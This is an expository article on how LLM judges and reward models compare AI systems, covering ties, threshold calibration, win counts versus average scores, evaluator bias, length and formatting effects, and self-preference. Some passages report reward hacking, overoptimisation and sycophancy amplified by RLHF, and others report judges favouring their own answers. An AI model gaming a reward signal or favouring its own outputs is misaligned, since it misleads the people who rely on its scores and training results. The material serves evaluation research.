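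### Instructions that push a judge to abstain

Developers often tell a judge to ignore features such as length, formatting or citations. This is meant to remove a bias, but it can also make the judge overlook real differences. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* examines this problem with TraceJudgeBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer displays citations and the other doesn't. The paper distinguishes three kinds of tie by what people find when they compare the same two answers.

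A **correct equivalence tie** occurs when the answers have the same content. In one part of the test, the researchers added source labels to an answer and changed nothing else. When told simply to choose the better answer, GPT-5.5 preferred the labeled version 85.8% of the time on general-knowledge questions. With the strictest instruction, it correctly judged every pair a tie.

A **calibrated boundary tie** is a judge's tie on a pair where people also see little or no difference. In 100 pairs where one answer explained its reasoning slightly more specifically than the other, at least one of two human annotators called a tie in 96. Under the two instructions just below the strictest, the three commercial judges called ties in 93% to 99.5% of pairs, close to the human result.

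A **resolution-destroying tie** occurs when people agree that one answer is better but the judge calls a tie. In another 100 pairs, both answers reached the right conclusion, but the one with citations left out a necessary step in the supporting evidence. Both annotators preferred the complete answer in 91 of these pairs. The table shows how often each judge called a tie as the instructions became stricter.

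| Instruction to the judge (paraphrased) | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better answer | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Do not prefer an answer just because it looks cited | 0% | 2.5% | 3% |
| Ignore citations, length and polish in themselves | 1% | 9% | 17% |
| Judge correctness first, then support and reasoning | 1% | 28.5% | 21% |
| Call a tie if both final answers are the same and correct | 98% | 89% | 85% |

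The bottom row is an extreme test because its instruction defines these pairs as ties, so the high rates mostly show that the judges followed the instruction. The row above it is more worrying because that instruction explicitly allows better support to decide the result. Counted by pair, Claude called 42 of the 100 pairs ties under it, and DeepSeek called 33. Only five of each judge's ties were among the nine pairs that people had called ties. The judges were hardly better at finding the human ties than random selection would have been.

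Small changes in a judge's instructions can greatly change how often it calls a tie. On a separate set of financial questions, Claude never called a tie under a faithful rewording of the instruction to judge correctness first. When another version required a tie whenever the final answers matched, Claude called every pair a tie.

The paper also tests a way for judges to ignore citations and still detect real differences. One call to the judge reduces both answers to their claims, reasoning and missing support, and another call compares the reduced versions. The three judges then chose the more complete answer in 97% to 100% of comparisons. This costs more than five times as much as a single call. The result doesn't show that hiding the citations was enough, because the first call has to list what support is missing and so may do part of the judging.

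Before relying on a new judge instruction, a developer can test it on pairs of responses that people consider equally good and on pairs where people agree which response is better. Ties should be common in the first set and rare in the second. If they are common in both, the judge's ties on new prompts are weak evidence that the responses are equally good.

### Tie rates across people, judges and reward models

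Tie rates differ widely even when evaluators see the same material. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025) compared people with GPT-4.1 on 5,103 battles between chatbots that search the web. People called 20.5% of the battles a tie and said that both answers were bad in another 11.4%. GPT-4.1 called only 4.25% a tie. It had been prompted to declare a tie when the answers cited the same sources and gave nearly identical information, a narrower test than most voters would apply.

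In the translation study by Deutsch and colleagues, Metric-X and COMET-22 resemble reward models: they are trained to give each translation a numerical score with many decimal places. They almost never gave tied scores. GPT-4 also scored each translation separately, but it gave tied scores about as often as the human experts or more often.

| Material | People | LLM judge | Trained scoring model |
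|---|---|---|---|
| Translations in three language pairs (Deutsch and colleagues) | 42–53% | 47–70%, GPT-4 scoring separately | 0.1–1.3% |
| Answers from chatbots that search the web (Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues) | 31.9%, including "both bad" | 4.25%, GPT-4.1 comparing directly | not tested |
| Answers with a missing step of support (*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*) | 9% | 0–89%, Claude Sonnet 4.6, depending on the instruction | not tested |

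No type of LLM judge has a characteristic tie rate. A judge may tie more often than people or much less often, depending on whether it grades answers separately or compares them, what its instructions say and how the developer combines its verdicts. In the bottom row, only the instruction changes, while the answers and the judge stay the same. A tie rate therefore depends on the whole protocol as well as the two systems, and readers need to know the protocol to interpret it.

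A reward model has no tie option unless the developer adds one, so a low tie rate doesn't mean that an evaluator is more accurate.

### Making a reward model declare ties

The usual way to add ties is to set a threshold, ε, on the difference between two scores. If the scores differ by no more than ε, the result is a tie. Otherwise, the higher score wins. With a Bradley-Terry reward model, a threshold of 0.2 means that A and B tie when A's predicted chance of being preferred to B is between about 45% and 55%.

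The threshold ε is hard to choose because a value that is too low counts arbitrary wins and one that is too high discards real wins. Deutsch and colleagues proposed tie calibration, which sets ε using pairs that people have already judged. It tries every observed score difference as the threshold and calculates the share of pairs on which the model's verdict matches the human one, counting matching ties as correct. It then keeps the threshold with the highest share.

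Six invented pairs show how this works. A positive difference means that the reward model scored A's answer higher.

| Score difference | Human verdict | Verdict with ε = 0 | Verdict with ε = 0.5 | Verdict with ε = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2.0 | A wins | A wins | A wins | A wins |
| +0.8 | A wins | A wins | A wins | tie |
| +0.5 | tie | A wins | tie | tie |
| −0.2 | tie | B wins | tie | tie |
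| −0.3 | A wins | B wins | tie | tie |
| −1.1 | B wins | B wins | B wins | B wins |
| **Matches** | | **3 of 6** | **5 of 6** | **4 of 6** |

The best threshold is 0.5. It turns the reward model's false win for B on the fifth pair into a tie, which still doesn't match the human verdict.

A weak evaluator remains weak after calibration. On English-to-German translations, Metric-X was the best of the automatic scorers that Deutsch and colleagues compared. At its best threshold, 60.5% of its verdicts matched the experts'. An evaluator that called every pair a tie would have matched 53.4%.

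A threshold may also stop working on new data. Deutsch and colleagues fitted thresholds for the scoring model BLEURT-20 to one year's translation data. The English-to-German threshold worked almost as well on another year's data, but the Chinese-to-English one did not, probably because the experts had tied 23% of the Chinese-to-English pairs in one year and 41% in the other. A developer therefore needs human verdicts on pairs similar to the ones being tested.

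Ties defined by a threshold may not divide answers into groups of equal quality. If three answers score 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8 and the tie threshold ε is 0.5, the middle answer ties with both of the others, but the highest still beats the lowest.

Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues later used a threshold on a different kind of score. GPT-4.1 listed the facts that a good answer should contain, and each answer's score reflected how many of them it supported. The researchers tried thresholds from 0.05 to 0.15 and chose 0.07, which split the battles that people had called ties most evenly among wins for one model, wins for the other and ties. When they drew the facts from the two answers without the web pages, they raised the threshold to 0.10 because there were fewer facts and the scores were coarser. Deutsch and colleagues instead choose the threshold that maximises agreement with people, which could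 give a different value for the same scores.

In their results, the fact-based scores made fewer mistakes than GPT-4.1 as a direct judge, mainly because they declared more ties. Where people had picked a winner, the fact-based scores picked the opposite winner in 817 battles, compared with 1,102 for the direct judge. But they also picked the same winner as people less often, in 1,862 battles compared with 2,298. When each method did pick a winner in these battles, the fact-based scores agreed with people about 70% of the time and the direct judge about 68%.

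A threshold can change which system leads. In the running example, A beats B by 265 to 235 under the reward model. If a threshold turned 70 of A's narrowest wins and 30 of B's into ties, B would lead by 205 to 195. The developer has no reference labels and would have to collect some before using tie calibration. Choosing a threshold to match the judge's tie rate would not solve the problem, because that rate may itself be wrong.

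### What a 40% tie rate supports

A tie rate of 40% means that, under one protocol, the evaluator picked a winner on 60% of the prompts. The measured win-loss difference can still be as large as 60 points, if one system wins all of those prompts. Two systems can also be equal overall without any ties, for example if half the prompts are coding prompts that A always wins and half are writing prompts that B always wins. The tie rate alone therefore does not show whether two systems are close overall.

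The tie rate also does not show that the answers were equally good on 40% of the prompts. That conclusion needs evidence that the evaluator can detect differences large enough to matter, and that the ties did not come from it contradicting itself or rejecting both answers. In the example, B leads by 165 to 140 with 195 ties. Without this evidence, even if every decided verdict is right, A could be better in all the ties or B could be, so the true win-loss difference for A could lie anywhere from +34 to −44 percentage points.

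Checking a random sample of the ties narrows this range. Suppose people compare the answers on 50 of the 195 tied prompts, call 30 pairs equal, prefer A in 13 and prefer B in 7. Scaled up to all 195 ties, that would add about 51 wins for A and 27 for B, bringing their totals to roughly 191 and 192. B's lead would shrink from 25 prompts to about 1, although a sample of 50 is too small to settle which system is ahead.

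## How can two evaluators name opposite winners for the same pair?

In the 500-prompt example, A leads by 30 wins under the reward model and B leads by 25 under the LLM judge. Chance may explain part of this, because another 500 prompts would give somewhat different counts. But two evaluators can favor opposite systems even with unlimited prompts. They may apply different criteria, one may record ties where the other picks a winner, or each may make more mistakes against a different system. A single reward model can also favor different systems depending on whether the developer counts its wins or averages its scores.

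### Ties can absorb a lead

A has +30 net wins under the reward model and −25 under the judge, a difference of 55. The table shows which prompts produce that difference.

| Reward model | Judge | Prompts | Effect of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | tie | 110 | +1 | +110 |
| B wins | tie | 85 | −1 | −85 |
| A wins | B wins | 60 | +2 | +120 |
| B wins | A wins | 45 | −2 | −90 |
| Same winner | Same winner | 200 | 0 | 0 |
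| **All prompts** | | **500** | | **+55** |

A tie changes the net win count by one because it removes a win, while an opposite verdict changes it by two because it takes a win from one system and gives it to the other. The judge's ties therefore account for 25 of the 55 net wins, and the opposite verdicts for 30.

Neither the judge's ties nor its opposite verdicts would be enough alone to put B ahead. If the judge had agreed with the reward model on every prompt where the judge picked a winner, A would still have led by 155 to 150. If the judge had kept its opposite verdicts but followed the reward model on the 195 prompts it called ties, each system would have won 250 prompts.

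The evaluators pick opposite winners on 105 prompts, but 90 of these cancel out, 45 in each direction, so only the other 15 affect the lead. Changes in verdict also mostly cancel out when one judge repeats the same comparisons. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare the same answers to 500 prompts more than once under unchanged instructions. Between the first two runs, 105 prompts moved between a win, a loss and a tie, 56 towards one system and 49 towards the other, so the overall score changed by only about one point out of 100.

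Ties can also reverse a result without any opposite verdicts, as in the earlier case where a threshold turned 70 of A's narrowest wins and 30 of B's into ties. This happens whenever the leader loses more wins to ties than its rival does, and the difference is larger than its lead.

In one comparison from Yorke's experiment, the named winner changed largely because the judge declared more ties. The comparison was between GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini, with a score above 50 favouring GPT-4.1 mini. The score was 53.45 under the default instructions, which tell the judge to write its own answer, look for errors and explain its reasoning. It fell to 49.36 under shorter instructions that asked only for the verdict. The tie rate rose from 18.5% to 43.5%, while the verdict switched directly from one system to the other on only 4.0% of prompts. Because the new score is so close to 50, it is better evidence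 that GPT-4.1 mini lost its lead than that o3-mini won.

A wide lead is much harder for extra ties to erase. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a model before and after reinforcement learning, and reports that the majority verdict of four LLM judges favoured the trained model by 63.3% to 13.3%, with 23.3% ties. People tied far more often, on about 41% of comparisons, but still favoured the trained model by 50.7% to 8.7%. To erase the judges' 50-point lead through extra ties alone, people would have had to turn wins for the trained model into ties on half of all comparisons.

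Ties can hide a real lead if the judge misses one system's strengths more often than the other's. Suppose A's answer is truly better on 260 prompts and B's on 240. A judge that never picks the worse answer, but calls a tie on 30% of A's better answers and 20% of B's, would report 182 wins for A and 192 for B. The judge's instructions can create this imbalance. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* showed that telling a judge to disregard citations can turn real differences in supporting evidence into ties. A system whose main advantage was better evidence would then lose more wins than its rival.

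### Counting wins is different from averaging scores

Suppose a reward model scores answers from A and B on ten prompts. A scores 0.2 points higher on six prompts and 1.0 point lower on the other four, so it wins 60% of the prompts. But its leads total 1.2 points and its deficits total 4, so its average score is 0.28 points below B's.

B is also ahead with soft votes. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, A has a 0.550 probability of winning when it leads by 0.2 and a 0.269 probability when it trails by 1.0. A's ten probabilities average 43.7%.

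Soft votes can disagree with the average score because a probability cannot fall below zero. Once A is almost certain to lose, a larger deficit hardly lowers its soft vote but still lowers the average score. In the bottom row of the table, soft votes agree with the win count instead.

| Scores on ten prompts | A's share of wins | A's average lead | A's average soft vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leads by 0.2 on six, trails by 1.0 on four | 60% | −0.28 | 43.7% |
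| A leads by 1.0 on eight, trails by 5.0 on two | 80% | −0.20 | 58.6% |

In the 500-prompt example, A wins 265 prompts under the reward model and B wins 235. Since 265/235 is about 1.13, B would have the higher average score if its average winning margin were more than about 13% wider than A's. A developer who reported only average scores might then find that the reward model and the judge agreed.

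One kind of answer can win most comparisons and still have a lower average score. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study reward models that may favour answers agreeing with a user's false belief over answers that correct it. They prove that people could prefer the agreeing answer in nearly every comparison while the reward model gives agreeing answers a lower average score. In their proof, most agreeing answers score high, but a rare few score low enough to pull the average down.

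Scores must be extreme for the average to reverse a 90% majority. For example, if every correction scores 0, 95% of agreeing answers score 3 and the other 5% score −60, people would prefer the agreeing answer about 90% of the time, but its average score would be −0.15. A 60-point deficit implies a chance of winning far too small to measure with any realistic number of votes. Such a reversal is therefore unlikely in practice, though a modest difference in margins is enough to reverse a close pair.

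The same problem can arise with LLM judges that report how strongly they prefer an answer. Yorke notes that Arena-Hard, the benchmark behind the experiment, counts a strong preference as three wins and a slight preference as one. Under that rule, a system with six slight wins and four strong losses trails 6 to 12.

Counting wins ignores the size of score differences. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) argues that this loses nothing if the evaluator cannot measure the size reliably. In a public sample of 480 answers, GPT-4.1-nano gave exactly 0.85 to 61% of them, and its scores correlated at only 0.39 with those of GPT-5, the reference. But when it gave two answers different scores, it ordered them as GPT-5 did 73.6% of the time. That figure excludes pairs with equal scores. Counting each of those pairs as half right lowers it to 64.1%, which weakens the evidence that the judge is better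 at comparing answers than at scoring them.

Average scores are still useful, and Sood accepts that win rates are insufficient for safety thresholds or for weighing costs against benefits. A system that is slightly better on most prompts but occasionally gives a disastrous answer can have a high win rate, whereas a reliable average would reflect how bad those answers are.

The average also depends on how widely the scores spread on each kind of prompt. A constant added to all the scores for one prompt cancels out, as *Poolwise* (2026) points out, but a difference in spread does not. If a reward model spreads its scores twice as widely on coding prompts as on writing prompts, each coding prompt has about twice the influence on the average but the same influence on the win count.

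### Unequal errors can move a close pair across 50%

An evaluator can name the wrong winner if its mistakes favour one system, as the 1,000-prompt example in the first section showed. To calculate the size of this effect, suppose that every prompt has a truly better answer and that the evaluator never calls a tie. Let p be the share of prompts on which A is truly better, qA the evaluator's accuracy on those prompts, and qB its accuracy on the prompts where B is better.

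The evaluator gives A a win in two situations. Either A is better and the evaluator is right, which happens on a share p × qA of the prompts, or B is better and the evaluator is wrong, which happens on a share (1 − p) × (1 − qB). Adding the two gives A's measured share of wins:

measured share = p qA + (1 − p)(1 − qB)

*Bayesian Calibration of Win Rate Estimation with LLM Evaluators* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) derives this formula and uses it to show that an imperfect evaluator generally reports the wrong win rate, no matter how many prompts it judges. The table applies the formula to four cases.

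| A's true share | Accuracy when A is better | Accuracy when B is better | Overall accuracy | A's measured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 51% |
| 52% | 70% | 78% | 74% | 47% |
| 52% | 78% | 70% | 74% | 55% |
| 60% | 70% | 78% | 73% | 51% |

With equal accuracies, A's lead shrinks but A still wins. With accuracies of 70% and 78%, the evaluator names B although A is better on more prompts. Rearranging the formula shows why:

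measured share − 1/2 = (qA + qB − 1)(p − 1/2) + (qA − qB)/2

The first part is A's true lead, reduced by the evaluator's mistakes. The second is evaluator bias, which favours the system whose better answers the evaluator recognises more reliably. If the two accuracies are equal and above 50%, the bias is zero and the true winner stays ahead.

With accuracies of 70% and 78%, the bias lowers A's share by 4 percentage points. When A's true share is 52%, its reduced lead is only about 1 point, so B wins. When A's true share is 60%, the reduced lead is 4.8 points, so A narrowly wins. This evaluator would name B whenever A's true share was below about 58%, so a bias that changes the winner of a close pair may not change it when the gap is wide.

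Two evaluators can be equally accurate and still name opposite winners. One that is more accurate on prompts where A is better can give A a 55% win rate, while one that is more accurate where B is better gives A 47%, even though both are right on about 74% of the prompts. Their accuracy therefore doesn't show which one named the right winner.

The direction of the error also depends on A's true share. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in the notation used here, the measured share is correct only when p equals (1 − qB) / (2 − qA − qB). With accuracies of 70% and 78%, the evaluator overstates A's share if the true share is below 42% and understates it if the true share is above 42%. In the paper's test on Chatbot Arena, GPT-4.1-mini's uncorrected win-rate estimates were biased for all six models.

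Evaluators that grade each system separately can also reverse an order. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge's bias can reverse the ranking if it differs between systems, including when every system is better than the judge. A bias that changes every system's score by the same amount doesn't affect the ranking.

Suppose a judge marks 100 yes-or-no questions by comparing each system's answers with its own, and 70 of its own answers are correct. Systems X and Y both get those 70 questions right. Of the other 30, X gets 10 right and Y gets 20 right. The judge marks those right answers wrong because they differ from its own, and it marks the systems' wrong answers correct because they match. It therefore gives X 90 marks and Y 80, although X answered 80 questions correctly and Y answered 90.

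Real judges make a milder version of this mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. The risk is therefore greatest when judging new systems that may be more accurate than the judge.

Dorner and colleagues also prove that an evaluator that agrees with the reference labels 85% of the time can overstate or understate a system's score by as much as 15 points. In the worst case, it overstates the weaker system's score and understates the stronger one's, and so ranks them in the wrong order even though they differ by almost 30 points. Errors are rarely so one-sided, but a small imbalance is enough to reverse the order of two systems with close scores.

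### The evaluators may apply different criteria

The error formula assumes that one answer is truly better. Gao and colleagues explicitly posit an "average human expert" whose preference determines which one. Without such an expert, the reward model and the judge may each be right by a different standard. If A's answers are more pleasant to read and B's are more accurate, a reward model trained on readers' votes may correctly favour A while a judge told to put accuracy first correctly favours B.

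Whether a reward model's score is an error depends on the standard used to judge it. Shapira and colleagues gave public reward models prompts containing a false belief, along with 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. Those scores are wrong if the standard is accuracy. But if the people who supplied the training votes preferred agreement, the reward model learned their preferences correctly. Shapira and colleagues therefore attribute the problem to the votes rather than to how the model learned from them.

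Whether a quality matters can depend on what the system is for. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* gives citations as an example. Source labels are a distraction if the developer cares only whether the final answer is right, but a clear link to the evidence is part of the answer's quality if users need to check it. Two judges with different instructions about citations could therefore name opposite winners, and the developer would have to decide which instruction matched the system's use.

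Changing the criteria does not always change the winner. When Yorke replaced the default criteria with ones that put accuracy first, the verdict changed between a win, a loss and a tie on 26.9% of prompts. Rerunning the judge with either set of criteria unchanged also changed the verdict on about 20% of prompts. The overall score barely moved, from 53.45 to 52.96, because the changes in each direction nearly cancelled out.

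The criteria can still matter a great deal on a single prompt. One of Yorke's prompts asked for a computer program and included three worked examples. GPT-4.1 mini's program failed all three and o3-mini's passed, yet in the first run the default judge gave the failing program a decisive win. The accuracy-first judge preferred the working program. The default judge also preferred it when Yorke repeated the test three months later, so the criteria may not have caused the original mistake.

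Agreement with voters does not show which criteria are right. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) compared five judges' verdicts with the votes on 4,000 Chatbot Arena battles. Claude Haiku 4.5 matched the voters more closely than Claude Opus 5.5, a larger model from the same company. Han and Kim conclude that Haiku's preferences are closer to the voters', but caution that this does not make its verdicts more correct.

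### Is there a single true winner?

If one system is better on every criterion that matters to the developer, it wins however the criteria are weighted. Otherwise the winner may depend on the weights. Suppose A leads by 0.3 points on accuracy and B leads by 0.2 points on clarity, both on the same scale. If accuracy has weight w and clarity has weight 1 − w, A wins when 0.3w > 0.2(1 − w), or w > 0.4. A developer who weights the two equally would be right to choose A, and one who gives accuracy a weight of 0.3 would be right to choose B.

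Some disagreements still come from errors rather than differences in taste. Nobody would defend choosing an answer because it appeared first, and few people who asked for a program would accept one that failed its own examples. A useful test is whether the developer would accept the evaluator's reason for preferring an answer. If not, the preference is an error. Preferring a longer answer can be reasonable or an error, since the extra length may make the answer more complete or may only be padding.

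A developer can usually make the question answerable by deciding what the system is for. A tax helpline might put correctness first, and a writing assistant might put style first. The developer also has to choose a set of prompts and decide whether to count wins or average scores, since the two methods give different winners in the ten-prompt example even if everyone accepts every score. If users disagree about what makes an answer good, the developer must also decide how to combine their preferences. Once those choices are fixed, there is normally one true winner unless the result is an exact draw, so at most one of two conflicting evaluators can be right.

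The verdicts alone cannot show which one that is. In the 500-prompt example, the reward model prefers A and the judge prefers B on 60 prompts. The reward model might be right on most of the 60 if the developer collected votes from ordinary users, but the judge might be right on most of them if the developer had specialists check the facts. Changing the labels would change the accuracies in the error formula and could change which evaluator is judged biased.

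## What makes an evaluator favour one system?

An evaluator's errors favour one system only if the systems differ in something the evaluator overrates or underrates. For example, a reward model that overrates long answers favours system A over system B if A writes longer answers, but favours neither if their answers are the same length. The difference can lie in how a developer trained the systems, how their answers look, or whether the judge itself wrote some of the answers.

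### Training on the evaluator's scores

Developers use reward models to train systems as well as to compare them. The system writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Some of those scores are too high by mistake. The program cannot distinguish them from deserved scores, so the system picks up the reward model's errors along with real improvements.

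Choosing answers by their reward scores has a similar effect without any training. Suppose a developer has system A write 16 answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose also that each score is the answer's true quality plus an unrelated random error, and that both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the chosen answer then scores 2.5 points above A's typical answer but is only 1.25 points better, because the rest of the difference is error. If B's answers are truly 1.5 points better than A's typical answer, A's chosen answers score one point higher than B's on average, although B's are a quarter of a point better.

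In this example, selection still improves A's answers, but stronger optimisation can make them worse. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces the evidence to Leo Gao and colleagues, who found in 2022 that the gap between a reward model's score and true quality grew along predictable curves as optimisation against the model increased. With enough optimisation, the score kept rising while quality levelled off and then fell, a pattern known as reward overoptimisation. Quality can fall because the easiest remaining way to raise the score may be to do something that harms the answer, such as padding it.

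The survey also covers more recent work, which found the same pattern in other methods:

- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits a system straight to preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Systems trained this way also deteriorate under strong optimisation, sometimes before the program has gone through the data once.
- For a broad class of methods that select among finished answers, including the best-of-16 method above, an initial improvement followed by a decline is inevitable.
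- Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the problem, but each round helps less than the one before.

A more accurate reward model may not be safer to train on. Some reward models write out their reasoning before giving a score, and these beat versions that give only a score on validation tests. Wang and colleagues report that this advantage shrank, and often reversed, once researchers trained systems against the reward models. Accuracy on a fixed set of answers therefore doesn't show how well an evaluator will judge answers from a system trained to score well with it.

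LLM judges have the same weakness when a developer uses their verdicts as training labels. The system learns the judge's blind spots and preferred phrasing as well as its sound preferences. If system B was trained on one judge's verdicts, a win for B under that judge is weaker evidence than the same win under an evaluator that took no part in the training. A reward model trained on the judge's verdicts is not a fully independent check either, because it may have learned the same errors.

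### VC-Soup

Reward scores and an LLM judge diverged in *VC-Soup* (2026), where Xu, Wu and colleagues compared ways of training a small model, LLaMA2-7B, to satisfy several values at once, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Every method used some form of DPO. They averaged each method's reward-model scores over 200 test prompts per dataset. They also had GPT-4 compare answers from their own method, VC-Soup, with those from each rival.

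One rival, DPO-LW, trains on all the values together by adding up a weighted penalty for each. In a test with three values, it scored higher than VC-Soup on harmlessness, 0.455 to 0.106, though lower on helpfulness and honesty. Xu and colleagues note that DPO-LW can have competitive reward scores and still do badly under GPT-4. They suggest two likely reasons:

1. Reward models learn from particular sets of preferences, so their scores may be calibrated differently from GPT-4's verdicts.
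2. Methods such as DPO-LW may exploit quirks of the reward models, which raises their scores while making their answers less natural.

The second explanation fits the research on overoptimisation, but DPO-LW's training doesn't use a reward model, so the link could only be indirect. A developer might choose among several versions of DPO-LW by their reward scores, or DPO-LW and the reward models might have learned the same quirks from similar human votes.

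VC-Soup uses reward models to filter its training data, keeping the pairs in which the preferred answer does well on all the values together. It then merges several trained models in different proportions and uses reward scores to choose among the results. Filtering alone raised the harmlessness score of a model trained for helpfulness from −2.555 to 0.116, while its helpfulness score fell from 2.371 to 2.095.

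GPT-4 preferred VC-Soup to every rival on every value tested. This is evidence against reward model exploitation as the main cause of the divergence, because VC-Soup should be at least as vulnerable to it as DPO-LW. VC-Soup's reward scores may still be inflated, since a system can be better than its rivals and also have learned some of the evaluator's errors. The GPT-4 results are the stronger evidence for VC-Soup because GPT-4 was not used to filter the data or choose the merged model.

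The first explanation is plausible but incomplete. A difference in calibration alone cannot reverse a verdict on a single prompt, because changing the scale leaves the higher score higher. For a verdict to reverse, the reward models and GPT-4 would have to rank the answers differently. That would not be surprising, since two of the reward models are built on GPT-2, a far smaller and older model than GPT-4.

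A third possible explanation is that Xu and colleagues average the reward scores but count GPT-4's wins. An average and a count can favour different systems even when every score is the same, as the previous section showed. Counting the reward models' wins prompt by prompt would test this without new data. To test for exploited quirks, a researcher could score the same answers with a reward model trained on unrelated votes and see whether DPO-LW's scores remain competitive.

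### Length and formatting

Length affects both reward models and LLM judges. Reward models learn to favour length from people, who often give higher ratings to longer answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that raters find complex answers hard to assess and take length as a sign of thoroughness. Systems trained on such a reward model write progressively longer answers, with repeated statements and empty phrases. Wang and colleagues cite research by Singhal and colleagues in which longer answers accounted for a large part of the apparent gains from standard training.

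LLM judges vary more. Soumik, in *Judging the Judges*, measured the preferences of five judges on a scale where zero is neutral and a positive number favours the longer answer:

| Judge | Length preference |
|---|---|
| Llama, Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash | +0.24 to +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |

When one answer was a cut-off version of the other, every judge chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so these preferences were not simply a response to the number of words. But if A writes longer answers than B, A may win when Gemini Flash is the judge and B may win when Claude Sonnet 4 is.

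Soumik found that formatting had a larger effect than the order of the answers. Style biases ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, mostly in favour of answers with headings, lists and bold text over plain prose, while position biases were no larger than 0.04. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* showed that citations can also influence a judge.

EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026) describes a preprint from Microsoft and Yonsei University on how often rewriting answers changed a judge's verdict. Rewriting answers as comprehensive lists reversed GPT-4o's choice in 39.4% of cases, and changing their length reversed it in 36.6%.

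The second figure and Soumik's finding that GPT-4o is almost neutral about length can both be right, because reversals in opposite directions cancel out in an average preference but still count towards a reversal rate. Some reversals may also be random, like the changes in Yorke's repeated runs. The average preference therefore matters more than the reversal rate when comparing systems.

#### What length control corrects

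Length control estimates what the result would be if both systems wrote equally long answers. In August 2024, LMArena applied such a correction for length and formatting to its public votes, and the ranking of chatbots changed. The usual method adds a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θA − θB + w × d)))

Here θA and θB are the systems' ratings, d is the extra length of A's answer, and w is the effect of length on the evaluator. A program estimates the ratings and w together from many comparisons. The corrected result uses only θA − θB. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) uses a version with four features: length, headings, bold text and lists.

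In the 500-prompt example, A wins 53% of the prompts under the reward model, which corresponds to a gap of 0.12 in the formula. Suppose each of A's answers is 100 words longer than B's, and 100 extra words add 0.20 to the gap under this reward model. Correcting for length gives a gap of 0.12 − 0.20 = −0.08, which lowers A's win rate to 48% and puts B ahead.

The correction treats the whole effect of length as bias. If A's extra 100 words contain a step that B left out, length control removes credit that A deserved. The correction also requires the length difference between A's and B's answers to vary. If A's answers are always 100 words longer, the results for this pair cannot show whether A wins because of length or quality. The developer would then have to estimate w from other comparisons with the same evaluator, since another evaluator's w may differ in size or sign.

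### Judges and their own answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to choose its own answers. In *Self-Preference of AI Judges* (September 2026), Arena found that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. For example, at that rate, a judge would pick its own answers in 68% of comparisons if people picked them in 40%.

Comparing how often a judge and human voters choose the judge's own answers accounts for the possibility that a strong model deserves to win often. However, it doesn't show whether the judge favours those answers because it wrote them. A judge that favours tables more than voters do, and also writes more tables than other models, will choose its own answers more often than voters would, but it might choose another model's tables just as readily.

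Removing the systems' names is not enough to prevent self-preference. Mahbub and Feng note in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* that leading judges can, even without labels, tell their own answers from those of other models. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could increase it.

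A judge might also favour other models from the same developer or family. Google's guidance on auditing judges warns of this, according to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026). The effect may be small. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) trained models to have different characters and had them score the same stories. A judge's character changed the scores it gave, but judges only slightly favoured stories by models that shared their character or family.

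Self-preference is mainly a problem for LLM judges. An ordinary reward model doesn't generate answers, so it can't favour its own. It could still learn to favour one model family's writing if a judge from that family supplied its training labels.

### How much self-preference is earned?

A judge may often pick its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues examined this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), using mathematics, factual questions and code, where researchers can check which answer is right. They separate legitimate self-preference, in which the judge's own answer is better, from harmful self-preference, in which it is worse.

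Suppose a judge compares its own answers with a rival's on 100 prompts, and its own answer is better on 70 of them. It picks its own answer on 63 of those 70 and on 12 of the other 30. The first 63 choices are correct and only the 12 are harmful, so the raw count of 75 makes its favouritism look stronger than it is.

Even the 12 harmful choices may have nothing to do with authorship. A judge that got a question wrong may also be unable to recognise the right answer, and would then make mistakes whoever wrote the wrong one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. For each prompt on which the judge's own answer lost to a rival's, they found another model's answer that had also lost to the same rival. They then measured how much more often the judge chose its own losing answer than the other model's.

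In the invented example, the judge picks its own losing answer 40% of the time (12 out of 30). If it also picks other models' losing answers 36% of the time, then 4 percentage points are self-preference and the other 36 are ordinary errors.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to the methods of four earlier studies, including the one by Chen and colleagues, using 37,448 comparisons. Only 51% of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. On average, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference measured by the original methods. On news summaries, for example, GPT-4 chose its own summary when it was the worse one a little under half the time, about as often as guessing would, and it chose other models' worse summaries even more often.

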